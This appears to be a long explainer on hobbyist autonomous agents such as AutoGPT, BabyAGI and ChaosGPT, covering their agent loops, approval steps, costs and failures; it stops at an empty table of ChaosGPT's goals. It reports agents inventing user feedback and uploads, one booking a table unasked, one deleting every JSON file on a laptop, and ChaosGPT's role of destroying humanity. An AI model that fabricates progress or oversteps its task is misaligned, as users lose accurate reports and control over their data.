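# Hobbyist autonomous agents, from ChaosGPT to Truth Terminal

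## What is a scaffolded agent, and who was building them?

A scaffolded agent is a language model connected to an ordinary computer program, called the scaffold, which gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it proposes, and calls it again with the results. In the spring of 2023, people with no connection to the AI laboratories began writing such programs and putting them online for anyone to copy. The best known were AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Within two weeks of AutoGPT's release, someone had given it the goal of destroying humanity and named it ChaosGPT. In 2024, Truth Terminal, an online persona that an artist in New Zealand ran on a model he had adjusted, set off a cryptocurrency craze that left it with holdings worth more than a million dollars on paper.

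### A model, a program and a loop

A language model, such as GPT-4, Claude or Llama, is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it produces a likely answer one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A bare model returns text and then stops, and it cannot open a web page or save a file.

Companies charge by the token for access to their models through an API, a connection over which a program sends text and gets a reply. Each model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take into account at once. For the standard version of GPT-4 in March 2023, this was 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, and both the request and the reply had to fit. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, says that the model "does not learn from its experience". So nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the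 program sends it again.

Much of what a scaffold does is send it again. Suppose a user wants a comparison of three pairs of headphones under $200, saved as a file. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that people were using AutoGPT for this kind of product research within weeks of its release.

On the first turn, the scaffold puts together a prompt containing the goal, a list of commands the scaffold can carry out (search the web, open a page, write a file, finish), and an instruction to reply in a fixed format, with a line of reasoning followed by one command. The model returns a line about needing candidates, then a command to search for "best headphones under $200". The scaffold, an ordinary program, extracts the command, runs the search, and gets back ten titles with links.

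On the second turn, the scaffold sends the whole first prompt again, plus the model's reply and the ten search results. The model returns a command to open the third link, a review of several pairs. The scaffold downloads the review and adds its text to the prompt for turn three. If all goes well, some turns later the model replies with a finished table and a command to write it to a file, and its next reply is the command to finish.

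This cycle is the agent loop. The model never accessed the internet itself. The scaffold matched the name of each command to a piece of code and ran that code, which required no understanding of headphones. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote AutoGPT, explained the idea in much this way in *A Fireside Chat* (2024), an interview with the British open-source organisation OpenUK. He considered a model's next-word prediction a fair imitation of a single "thought", and used conventional programming techniques, many of them from games, to chain the thoughts together. A scaffold can also require a human to approve each command before it runs, and AutoGPT could be used with or without this step.

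Resending the earlier text makes each turn cost more than the last. At launch, OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 tokens sent to GPT-4 and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens returned. If the opening prompt is 1,000 tokens and the reply is 100, the first turn costs 3.6 cents. If the agent then adds 700 tokens of search results, the second turn sends 1,800 tokens and, with another 100-token reply, costs 6 cents. A call that nearly fills the context window costs about 25 cents, and fifty such calls cost about $12.

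The context window can also fill up. A 5,000-word review comes to about 6,700 tokens, which would not fit alongside the 1,900 already there. The scaffold then has to cut or summarise the text, or move older material to an outside store. Early agents often used a vector database for this, which finds texts by similarity of meaning, so the scaffold could retrieve the few notes that seemed relevant to the current step.

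Researchers had worked out the pattern before hobbyists took it up. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a Google model answer questions by alternating written thoughts with three Wikipedia commands (search, look up, finish). A frequent failure was that the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

### What changed in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and AutoGPT appeared sixteen days later. The usual explanation is that GPT-4 was the first model good enough to keep a loop running. This has some merit, because a scaffold can only act on a reply it can parse. A model that breaks the required format one time in twenty has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing twenty turns without a malformed reply. At one time in a hundred, the chance is 82%. A scaffold can ask again after a bad reply, but that takes another call. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4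 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, could be hard to tell apart in casual conversation, but that GPT-4 was more reliable and handled more nuanced instructions once a task was complex enough.

GPT-4's API also accepted a "system" message, in which a developer sets the model's task and style in advance. In a launch thread archived on Thread Reader, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave one example of its use: an AI that always answers in JSON. A scaffold needs replies in a format like JSON, whose labelled fields ordinary programs can read without guesswork.

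Still, GPT-4 was less necessary than the story suggests. Yao and colleagues had also tried their loop on GPT-3, a family of models OpenAI had sold access to since 2020, and it worked better there than on Google's model. An outsider could have built a working loop in 2022, though it might not have seemed worth the trouble. On one set of multi-step questions, Google's model got 27.4% exactly right using the loop with Wikipedia commands, and 29.4% by reasoning without tools. In a text-based game, however, the same method easily beat systems trained on thousands of examples.

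Access to GPT-4 was also limited. Its API opened with a waitlist, and a subscription to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, did not include API access. In July, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that every developer with a record of successful payments could use the model. Millions had requested access by then. From March, any paying customer could use the API for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. Many of the people who tried an agent that spring were therefore probably not using GPT-4, which limits what can be concluded from their disappointment.

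Accounts differ on whether BabyAGI came before GPT-4. Its maker, Yohei Nakajima, thought he had built the first version before GPT-4, he said later that year in *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. But the project's early description on the code-hosting site GitHub dates the original agent to 28 March, two weeks after GPT-4 launched. Nakajima may have misremembered, or he may have been using an older model.

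### Renting, adjusting and training

"Building an AI" can mean very different amounts of work, and press accounts of these episodes did not always keep them apart.

The simplest option is to write a scaffold around a rented model. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were both built this way. It takes a computer, an API account and some code, which for BabyAGI came to 105 lines. ChaosGPT's maker did not need to write a scaffold, because AutoGPT already accepted whatever goals a user typed in. Someone who rents a model also depends on the company that runs it. That company decides which requests the model will refuse, can close an account, and can retire the model altogether, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4 from its API in October 2026.

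Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The builder starts with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, and trains it a little more on a small set of texts to change its style or behaviour. The model's maker cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Truth Terminal is the only one of the four that involved fine-tuning. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey fine-tuned Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters through conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. He then gave the system limited autonomy to post on X, so it had a scaffold as well.

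No one in these episodes tried to train a frontier model from scratch, which takes industrial-scale resources. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI spent two years rebuilding its software and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division. Altman has said the training cost more than $100 million.

All four agents thus got their abilities from a large company's model. OpenAI said that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come mainly from the long first stage of training, on a vast body of text, and that later tuning served to steer the model. If the same is true of a hobbyist's fine-tuning, Ayrey could greatly change what his model talked about and in what voice, but could do little to make it more capable.

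### The builders

Richards was a games developer in his mid-twenties. He graduated from Edinburgh Napier University in 2020, according to his AI Engineer conference biography, *Toran Bruce Richards*, and ran a small company, Significant Gravitas, that brought video-game technology to other industries. He told OpenUK that its clients included defence contractors and government ecological centres, and that the work was sometimes fulfilling but did not have the global impact he wanted. He had been experimenting since OpenAI released its Davinci model, and he objected to the idea that he had made AutoGPT in a month, calling it the culmination of many earlier projects.

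Nakajima was a venture capitalist and remained one. He had played with code since high school but had not become a developer. He had discovered OpenAI's API the previous August and had been making one or two small AI projects a week, of which BabyAGI was the 70th. It was inspired by HustleGPT, a fad in which people asked ChatGPT to be their business co-founder and followed its instructions. Nakajima wondered whether he could remove the person, and gave himself a weekend to prototype an "autonomous startup founder". ChatGPT wrote much of his code in this period. Months after BabyAGI made him famous, he was still pasting his programs into GitHub's website by hand because he did not know how to use Git, the standard tool for uploading them.

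Both men published their software with warnings. On the *Auto-GPT* page of PyPI, a public library of Python software, the developers described the program as experimental and cautioned that the newest code might often be broken. In a notice reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, Nakajima warned that his framework was built by someone who "has never held a job as a developer" and that it was not for production use.

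ChaosGPT's maker stayed anonymous. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) describes Andy Ayrey, who made Truth Terminal, as a performance artist and independent researcher. That background sets Truth Terminal apart from the other agents. Richards and Nakajima wanted software that would complete tasks, whereas Ayrey made something closer to a performance, so it would be unfair to judge their agents and his by the same test.

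A hobbyist here is someone who builds an agent on their own initiative, outside any AI laboratory, using models trained by others and the money and computing power available to a private person. The term covers both Richards, who programmed for a living, and Nakajima, who never had, regardless of what later became of their projects. Nakajima sounded out a few investors about turning BabyAGI into a company, but decided he did not want to run one alongside his fund and kept it as a side project. AutoGPT soon stopped being a hobbyist's agent. Richards took $12 million in investment, and by the end of 2024 his company had eight full-time employees, according to OpenUK's *Case study* (2024).

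### Timeline

- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, with a waitlist for the API.
- **28 March 2023:** Nakajima's original "task-driven autonomous agent" dates from this day.
- **30 March 2023:** Richards uploads AutoGPT to GitHub.
- **3 April 2023:** Nakajima opens a public repository for BabyAGI, a pared-down version of his agent.
- **By 10 April 2023:** ChaosGPT, which is AutoGPT with the goal of destroying humanity, reaches the national news in the United States.
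- **July 2023:** OpenAI opens the GPT-4 API to all existing customers with a payment record.
- **October 2023:** AutoGPT's parent company announces its $12 million investment.
- **September 2024:** Nakajima archives the original BabyAGI and starts afresh under the same name.
- **October 2024:** Goatseus Maximus, a cryptocurrency token inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, makes the agent what some call the first AI millionaire.

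## How did AutoGPT and BabyAGI work?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI both called a language model in a loop. In AutoGPT, each reply ended with a command, such as a web search, and the scaffold carried it out. In Nakajima's original BabyAGI, the replies were to-do list tasks and written answers to them, and the scaffold only stored them.

### AutoGPT's prompt

At the start of a run, the user gave the agent a name, a short role and up to five goals. In the early README, the introductory page of the code repository, Richards presented AutoGPT as a program that develops and manages businesses by itself to increase net worth. Users could enter any other role, because the scaffold pasted their words into the top of a fixed prompt.

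Weng (2023) reproduced that prompt in a long blog post on agents built from language models. After the name and role comes an instruction to make every decision independently, without help from the user, and to "pursue simple strategies with no legal complications". Below the goals is a list of constraints. One of them puts the agent's short-term memory at about 4,000 words and advises saving important information to files immediately. Then come twenty commands, each with its exact name and the arguments it needs:

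| Purpose | Commands |
|---|---|
| Web | search Google; open a page and look for the answer to a question |
| Files | write, read, append to, delete, search |
| Code | copy a repository, analyse code, improve code, write tests, run a Python file |
| Helper agents | start, message, list, delete |
| Other | generate an image, send a tweet, do nothing, declare the task complete |

The prompt ends with the reply format. The model first writes its thought, its reasoning, a short plan, some self-criticism and a summary that AutoGPT could read aloud, and then it writes one command. The order matters because a model generates each word from the text before it, so the reasoning can shape the command, as in the loop that Yao and colleagues had built the year before.

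A developer who goes by stevenic analyzed the prompt in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Stevenic spent a night feeding it to GPT-4 and doing the scaffold's work by hand. Removing the reasoning field caused problems, but stevenic was not convinced that the criticism field was needed.

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) lists this monologue before every action as one of five properties that define an AutoGPT-style agent. The other four are that it gets only high-level goals at the start, uses tools based on simple instructions and a few examples, has a searchable long-term memory, and needs little work to adapt to a new task. AutoGPT's stock prompt listed its commands without examples of their use. When Yang and colleagues described tools that way, the models performed poorly, but adding one to three examples improved their performance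 significantly.

### One step of the loop

Han Xiao of the software company Jina AI printed a complete step. In Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, the agent is "VueGPT", whose role is to build websites with VueJS, a toolkit for web pages. Its job was to make a to-do-list site. The model's reply, in paraphrase, was:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Thoughts | See whether VueJS has an update and install it, then start on the site |
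| Reasoning | The newest stable version has the latest features and bug fixes |
| Plan | Look for updates; install any; build the site |
| Criticism | None |
| Next action | Command: google. Input: "VueJS latest version update" |

AutoGPT then paused for the user's permission. Once the user typed "y", the scaffold ran the search. If the model had made up a command not on the list, the scaffold would have returned an error message and called the model again. Weng observed that much of AutoGPT's code deals with parsing replies.

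Next, the scaffold combined the model's reply and the search results into one text and saved it to memory. The next call contained the fixed prompt, some entries from memory, the recent conversation and a request for the next command. As far as stevenic could tell, this sent every reply back to the model twice, once from memory and once in the conversation, and the user paid for both copies.

The memory could be a vector database, which stores each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. To find relevant entries, it scores each stored list by multiplying it, number by number, with the list for the current text and adding up the products. Specialised databases have shortcuts for searching millions of entries this way. Xiao thought a specialised database was overkill for AutoGPT, whose memory would rarely hold even 10,000 entries. An ordinary program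 can compare all 10,000 in under a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds.

Each helper agent was in effect just another call to a language model, usually the cheaper GPT-3.5. In stevenic's test, the goal was a short story about flowers. The main model issued a search for the meanings of flowers, which returned a list of roses (white for purity, yellow for jealousy). It then issued a command to start a helper named "Idea Generator" to come up with plots. But the helper received only the prompt that the main model had written for it, which left out the list.

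Some turns later, the model had eight rated plots and needed to pick one. It wrote a Python program to find the highest rating and submitted it to a command named "evaluate_code", which passed the code to another model call that could only guess at the output. The version of the prompt that Weng copied uses the less misleading name "analyze_code". The program would not have run anyway, because it contains apostrophes that Python would take for the end of a piece of text. When stevenic added a command for making a choice, the model named the top-rated plot, about a botanist and a rare orchid, in one reply.

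stevenic concluded that a model needs tools for getting information from outside, but gains nothing by calling another model for a decision it could make itself. Dropping the helpers from a scaffold of stevenic's own roughly halved the number of calls. This was one person's experience, and the analysis of AutoGPT rests on a single task, though the faults it turned up were faults of design and not bad luck.

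### The approval step and continuous mode

By default, AutoGPT needed the user's permission for each action. In the first days, the user had to type "NEXT COMMAND" after every action. By the time Xiao wrote, two weeks after the release, typing "y" was enough, and "y -10" approved the next ten commands in advance. The user could also type feedback, which went to the model as text, or "n" to quit.

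How much protection this gave depended on the command. A user could easily judge a web search from its search terms, but a command to run a Python file included only the file's name. To know what the program would do, the user had to have read it some steps earlier, when the agent wrote it.

Continuous mode removed the pause. When the user started the program with "--continuous", the scaffold ran each command as soon as the model returned it, until the model marked the task complete or the user pressed Ctrl+C. The developers put a skull and a warning sign on the README section about this mode. They did not recommend using it and warned that it might cause the agent to "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise".

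Continuous mode only took away the user's chance to stop a bad command before it ran. The model, the prompt and the twenty commands stayed the same, and the prompt ruled out user assistance even when someone was approving every step. Later versions put some limits back. According to AutoGPT's official user guide, a user could cap the number of continuous steps, and the agent could only reach files inside its own workspace folder unless the user turned that restriction off. The developers advised turning it off only in an isolated environment where the agent could do no damage.

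### What a task cost

Each step was at least one paid call, and Xiao worked out what that could add up to at GPT-4's launch prices. He assumed that every step used 8,000 tokens, practically the whole context window, with 80% going to the prompt and 20% to the reply:

| | Tokens | Price per 1,000 tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6,400 | $0.03 | $0.192 |
| Reply | 1,600 | $0.06 | $0.096 |
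| One step | 8,000 | | $0.288 |
| Fifty steps | 400,000 | | $14.40 |

Xiao estimated that a small task takes about fifty steps but gave no data for that figure. The $14.40 is closer to a maximum than an average, because the first steps of a run use far less than the full window and replies were usually much shorter than 1,600 tokens. The VueJS reply is a little over a hundred words, or perhaps 200 tokens with its field names. With a 200-token reply and a prompt averaging 4,000 tokens, a step costs 13.2 cents and fifty steps cost $6.60.

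The developers' spending also suggests a lower cost per step. In the README, they asked for donations, saying that a full day of development could easily cost $20. At Xiao's rate, $20 pays for only 69 steps, which seems few for a day of testing, though some of it may have used GPT-3.5.

Even at half Xiao's price, a failed task was expensive, and in continuous mode nobody was there to notice the failure. An agent left running for eight hours at one call every ten seconds would make 2,880 calls. At the full-window rate, these would cost about $830 unless the account hit a spending limit first. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental charges like these were the most immediate risk of the new agents.

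### BabyAGI's to-do list

Nakajima modelled BabyAGI on his own working day. He tackles the first thing on his list in the morning, adds tasks as the day goes on, and reviews and reorders them at night, he told Fast Company Middle East. In his README for *babyagi* (2023), he described the program as an infinite loop that does much the same. In pseudocode:

```
tasks = [first task]

repeat forever:
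    task   = remove the first item from tasks
    result = ask the model to do the task, given the objective
    store the result in a vector database
    new    = ask the model what tasks follow from the result
    add new to tasks
    tasks  = ask the model to reorder the list
```

The user supplied the objective and the first task, which might be "Make a to-do list". People often described BabyAGI as an execution agent, a task creation agent and a prioritisation agent working together. Nakajima used those names for three functions in his code. Each function filled in a short prompt and sent it to OpenAI's API, so one pass through the loop took three calls.

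In the step marked "do the task", the scaffold only sent the model the objective and the task, then saved the text it returned as the result. It could not search, access files or run code. If the task was to email a customer, it produced text about doing so but sent no email. Kahn reported that Nakajima's original did not carry out its responses, yet the same article introduces BabyAGI as software that takes actions across the internet. That description was true of versions with tools, which other developers had made by then.

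One group that did so was LangChain, which makes an open-source library for linking calls to language models. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes the agent as one that can "pretend to execute tasks". In the guide's example run, the objective was a report on that day's weather in San Francisco. With no source of weather data, the model made up its results. Its answer to the second task claimed that it had gathered the forecast, with a low of 55 degrees Fahrenheit and a high of 68, and its answer to the third gave the range as 60 to 70.

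The two ranges differ partly because of how the memory worked. In LangChain's version, the scaffold searched the database before each task for up to five related entries, but gave the model only the names of those earlier tasks, not their results. The search query was always the overall objective, regardless of the current task. So when the model answered the third task, its prompt included the name of the earlier temperature lookup but not the temperature it had found.

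LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide for another programming language, shows a similar request run with a web search tool added. The tool clearly helped, and the first result was a usable report: sunny, 70 degrees, light winds and low humidity. The objective was a short weather report, so the agent could have stopped there.

It kept going, and the model added eight more tasks. After the fourth pass at least twelve were waiting, including graphs of the past month's weather and comparisons between the forecast and various averages. Some of the lists break off mid-sentence, presumably because the model's reply reached its maximum length, so tasks past that point were lost. The run ended after ten passes because the developers had set that limit.

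### What both designs lacked

Neither scaffold checked whether a step had worked. In the San Francisco run, one task was to create a graph of the past week's temperature, wind speed and humidity. The result was a sentence describing such a graph. The scaffold, which would have accepted any non-empty text as a completed task, stored the sentence and moved on. The next result referred to a second graph that did not exist either.

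AutoGPT was somewhat better off, because its commands had real outcomes. A Python file either runs or produces an error, and the scaffold put the error message into the next prompt for the model to react to. But the model still had to notice the error, and Weng listed difficulty in adjusting plans after unexpected errors among the main weaknesses of such agents. The model wrote the criticism field in the same reply as the command, before the command had run, so it could only criticise what it intended to do. AutoGPT's developers later added an optional "Self-Feedback Mode", described in its documentation, in which the agent checked its actions against its goals. This used more tokens and still relied on a model's judgement of its own work.

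AutoGPT also had trouble stopping at the right time. "Task complete" was one of its twenty commands, and a run ended by itself only if the model chose it, which could happen too early or never. Xiao cited users who had left AutoGPT running all night and found it still stuck in a loop. He blamed the small set of commands and GPT-4's limited ability to break a problem into steps those commands could carry out. That may explain why an agent got stuck, but a simple rule in the scaffold, such as quitting after the same command had failed three times, could have ended many of those runs without a better model.

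BabyAGI had no command for finishing. In *What is BabyAGI?*, an explainer for IBM, Belcic and Stryker write that the loop continues until the task list is empty or the agent meets some other stopping condition. The list was unlikely to empty, because each pass removed one task and usually added several, and the prompt for reordering the list, as LangChain reproduced it, forbids the model to remove any. In LangChain's first version, even an empty list would not have ended the loop. Nakajima addressed the problem in his next versions, starting with BabyBeeAGI in late April 2023, which could stop once it had completed its task, according to the software company Taskade. In the later BabyCatAGI, the list could only get shorter, because the model drew it up just once, at the start, according to E2B, a directory of agents.

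Finally, neither agent could reuse a procedure it had already worked out. Xiao gave the example of a user who pays $14.40 for a Christmas recipe and then wants one for Thanksgiving. The requests differ by one word, but AutoGPT would start from scratch and the user would pay the full price again. A programmer would have solved the first problem by writing a function that takes the festival as its input. AutoGPT's commands let the model write a Python file and run it later, so a determined user could have got it to save a method this way. But the scaffold did not turn a successful series of steps into a new command, and its memory held only a record of what the model had written and the responses it had received.

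BabyAGI could lose even a plain fact this way. In the San Francisco run, the fifth task was to research the average wind speed over the past month, and the answer was 3.2 metres per second. The tenth task had exactly the same wording, but this time the answer was 2.7. Nakajima worked on the problem of reuse when he started over in 2024. According to Belcic and Stryker, the new BabyAGI keeps functions in a database so that the agent can load, rerun and update them.

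## What did people get done with AutoGPT and BabyAGI?

People who tested AutoGPT and BabyAGI in the spring of 2023 found that the agents could gather material from the web and write it up, but seldom produced usable results on longer tasks. Interest in the agents grew much faster than evidence that they worked.

AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars on GitHub in seven days, by Xiao's count. On 16 April, Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, put the total at 74,000 in a post that Lifehacker Australia reproduced. That was more than PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, had. According to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on 21 April, when BabyAGI had about 12,000.

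By October 2023, AutoGPT had 150,000 GitHub stars, more than 460 contributors and 47,000 members in its online community, according to *The Future of Work* (Richards, Naihin and van der Leer, 2023), a talk at a developers' conference. None of these figures measures how many people had completed a task with it. Any GitHub user can star a project with one click, without downloading it, so the star count includes both daily users and people who saw a video and bookmarked the page.

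### Successes that users reported

The most convincing reports involved product research. In the headphones run, the user gave AutoGPT four instructions: research the market, list the top five models with pros and cons, add prices and save the analysis, then terminate. AutoGPT produced a plain text file with a ranking. Another user posed as a shoe company and asked about the top five competitors in waterproof shoes, and the model flagged some reviews as possibly fake and tried to check the reviewers. Others had AutoGPT summarise recent news and outline a podcast episode, and Kahn mentions people who used BabyAGI to look for sales prospects.

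These reports are plausible because the agents could find the information through web searches, the output was text, and a list with one mistake in it still has some value. But the reports come mostly from enthusiasts' posts, which rarely showed whether anyone had checked the prices or rankings. Fan warned that most of the impressive demonstrations were "heavily cherry-picked". If an agent succeeds one time in five, its owner can record several attempts and post only the one that worked.

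Some claims looked less impressive on inspection. Joshua Browder said that he had given AutoGPT access to his bank account and email and was $217.85 better off. Most of the money came from cancelled subscriptions and gym memberships, and from a complaint about an aeroplane's Wi-Fi. But Browder runs DoNotPay, a company that automates consumer disputes, and he had connected AutoGPT through its software. In *The insane promise*, a reporter for the technology site New Atlas suspected that DoNotPay had done most of the work.

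### Trials by outsiders

Will Knight of Wired asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one. In his most successful session with AutoGPT, Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware asked it to build a three-page website for an invented company called Geek-in-Chief Designs. It produced the three pages after 45 minutes and dozens of steps. He had specified that the company collected no user data, but the privacy policy said that it might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. The home page praised a team of experienced developers who did not exist.

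Piltch then asked BabyAGI for five Windows 11 tutorials. It repeatedly wrote the first one on its list, replaced the whole list, and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. He stopped the program by hand. The tutorials were somewhat more accurate than AutoGPT's attempt at a similar task, which had confused the Start menu with a separate product called Start11.

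The New Atlas reporter, who had last programmed in the 1980s, got AutoGPT running by pasting error messages into ChatGPT. The best of four runs produced lyrics and chords for five campfire songs, spread across three files. The agent then spent at least ten more steps searching music websites for others but added none. An agent meant to design a birthday card returned the text it had been given plus three short bullet points. The agent meant to find technology stories got stuck in a search loop almost at once, and the one meant to manage social media wrote a bland strategy document before it also got stuck.

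Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, had a better experience, which he described in *Why I Fired My AI Agent* in The New Atlantis. He asked AutoGPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. When its searches returned poor results, the agent changed its code to use a different search engine and ran it again. Without being asked, it also began reserving a table using his email address. O'Dell writes that it made the booking but mentions no confirmation from a restaurant, and AutoGPT's standard commands did not include sending email. AgentGPT, a similar agent that runs in a web browser, returned a list of available restaurants and a booking site for the same request.

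The bills from these trials suggest that most requests went to models cheaper than GPT-4, such as GPT-3.5. The song finder made 94 requests for about 45 cents. At GPT-4's launch price, that would have bought 15,000 tokens of input, or 160 per request, and AutoGPT's list of commands alone was longer than that. O'Dell spent less than 20 cents in a couple of hours, which was too little to fill GPT-4's context window once. The trials are therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do in the same scaffold.

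### Why the runs went wrong

The limited size of the context window explains some of the repetition. Once a finished step dropped out of the prompt, the model was likely to propose it again unless a search of the agent's memory retrieved it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also blamed the finite context window for agents going "off the rails".

Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because the New Atlas story finder got stuck too early to have forgotten much. The reporter concluded that it could not interpret the websites it visited. The song finder, by contrast, had finished its task, but the model did not mark it as complete.

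Invented facts did more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because the scaffold fed them back to the model. While writing a Windows tutorial for Piltch, AutoGPT generated a plan to test it on a group of users, and he approved the step out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the output stated that the tutorial had been refined based on their feedback, though there were no users and the text had barely changed. In the website run, the output described uploading the pages to a server, but AutoGPT had no login details for it and, as far as Piltch knew, no command for uploading. The next output referred to "our successes" with the transfer. Once such a sentence is in the prompt, it looks much like a record of a real event, and the model builds on it.

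Agents also drifted from what the user had asked for. Sometimes they did too much, as with the reservation in Lyon. Silen Naihin of the AutoGPT team showed the conference a post about Open Interpreter, another open-source agent. Its user had asked it to delete the JSON files in one folder, and it had reportedly deleted every JSON file on the laptop. In other cases, agents planned tasks they could not carry out. BabyAGI's default objective was "Solve World Hunger", and in Piltch's test its task list included working with governments and establishing food banks.

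Many of these errors began with a vague request. Piltch admitted that he had given AutoGPT too little information for a good website, and said a human designer would have asked him questions. AutoGPT's prompt ruled out help from the user, so the program stopped only for approval and filled the gaps with generic text. It did accept typed feedback at every approval step, so Piltch overstated the problem when he wrote that a user could not intervene until the end. But the user had to notice what information was missing, and someone who had approved a hundred steps in advance would not be looking for it.

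### Fifty steps in a row

Long tasks are hard even for an agent that is right most of the time. Suppose a task takes fifty steps, which is Xiao's estimate for a small one. Suppose also that every step must succeed, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would then complete about 8% of its tasks (0.95^50), and one that succeeds at 99% would complete about 61%. To complete half of its tasks, an agent would need to succeed at about 98.6% of steps.

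This calculation leaves out repair. O'Dell's agent noticed that its first searches had failed and tried another way. The table adds one retry, with the same chance of success as the first attempt, whenever the agent notices that a step has failed:

| Success per step | No repair | Notices half its failures | Notices all its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 26% | 88% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 99.5% |

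An agent that makes a mistake every twenty steps but always catches it does better than one that makes a mistake every hundred steps and never catches it. AutoGPT could catch some kinds of mistakes much more easily than others. If it wrote a program that crashed, it got an error message, but if it made up a survey of users, it got nothing back to show that the survey was false.

The assumption that every step must succeed is also too strict, since a useless search wastes a little money and does no other harm. But assuming that steps fail independently can overstate how much a retry helps. An agent that cannot read a website will probably fail again for the same reason, and a false statement in its memory makes later steps more likely to go wrong. The 8% is therefore not an estimate of AutoGPT's success rate, and none of these testers measured its reliability per step. The arithmetic does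 show how a modest improvement in a model can turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

Some mistakes also cannot be undone by retrying. Naihin told the conference that commercial use would require 100% reliability, not 99%, because one email sent in error could lose a contract.

### What became of the projects

By the summer of 2023, volunteers had proposed more changes to AutoGPT's code than its developers could use, at one point one every two hours. The developers had no good way to tell which changes were improvements, so they built a benchmark. During August, the success rates of several open-source agents on the benchmark rose from roughly 35% to 55%, though Naihin called the results noisy and unsuitable for a research paper.

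In October, the company announced $12 million in funding from Redpoint Ventures. The team said it chose Redpoint partly because the firm was committed to keeping the project open source. The money was for building a better general-purpose agent, but the product that followed was rather different.

In September 2024, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform* (Richards, 2024) described an agent as an automated workflow that the user builds from blocks. A block might be an email account, a script, a condition or a call to a language model, and an agent did not have to include a language model. In the 2023 program, the model had chosen every action. Now the user could set the sequence in advance and leave particular steps to the model, and Richards promised "reliable and predictable task execution". A fixed sequence prevents much of the looping and drifting, but the user has to do the planning. The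 new platform also had a more restrictive licence, which barred others from using it in competing products, though most of the older code kept its permissive licence.

The company has since returned some of the planning to the software. AI Engineer's *AutoGPT* (2026) describes a feature that turns a plain-English request into a workflow, which the user can inspect step by step. In late 2026, AutoGPT's website advertises a team of "AI experts" for research, sales and other office work, and still offers the visual builder for people who want precise control. The original program still exists as AutoGPT Classic. The repository had about 186,900 stars in August 2026.

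BabyAGI stayed small. After several variants in 2023, Nakajima concluded that the best way to make a general agent was to build "the simplest thing that can build itself". One example in the README for the new *babyagi* is a request to fetch the day's score from the sports site ESPN and email it to someone. If the program's stored functions aren't enough, it writes the missing ones. Nakajima warned that these features might not work as intended, and said he was working on them alone, on nights and weekends.

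An even simpler version, babyagi-2o, writes its own tools as it works and tries again after errors. It had 315 stars about nine months after its creation, according to SourcePulse's *babyagi-2o*. The AI Agent Knowledge Base, a wiki, also lists a BabyAGI 3 for everyday jobs such as research, email and scheduling.

One hobby project from the same spring grew into a large business. Anton Osika wrote gpt-engineer as a weekend side project, and its repository dates from 29 April 2023, according to Brevis Research's *GPT-Engineer* (2026). The program turned a description of an application into a complete set of code. Unlike AutoGPT, it first asked the user clarifying questions and wrote a specification. It reached 40,000 stars within two months of its public launch in June, and Osika and a co-founder followed it with a web version for people who do not program. According to Contrary Research, the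 company they founded in late 2023 is called Lovable, and the web product took that name about a year later. Asplund, in *Lovable vs Bolt.new vs Cursor*, estimated its annualised revenue at $7 million by the end of 2024. The original gpt-engineer repository became a read-only archive in April 2026.

Osika's program won out even though AutoGPT had far more GitHub stars. It had a narrower job, and its users could see fairly quickly whether the result ran. The AutoGPT team had come to a similar view by October 2023, when Naihin told the conference that "code is king" and that coding agents were the stepping stone to general ones.

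In 2026, OpenClaw revived the original idea of giving a program a single goal and free use of the user's computer. The open-source personal agent gained more than 80,000 stars in days. *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw*, an essay from a business that sells more tightly managed agents, attributes the difference from earlier agents to better models, which can recover when a first attempt fails. It retells one user's story that, when an online booking service had no table, the agent found and downloaded voice software, telephoned the restaurant, and got a reservation.

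## What did ChaosGPT actually do?

ChaosGPT was a copy of AutoGPT that an anonymous user had told to destroy humanity. In a video the user posted on 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT's release, the program searched the web for weapons, tried and failed to get help from another model, and wrote tweets. The run was much like the failed website and songbook projects of that spring. Its text described large ambitions, but its commands were searches and short pieces of writing.

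### The run of 5 April

The maker filled in the same fields as any other AutoGPT user. The name was ChaosGPT and the role was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", as reported in The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Then came five goals, each with a line of explanation. Someone copied them into *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In paraphrase:

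| Goal | Explanation |
|---|---|
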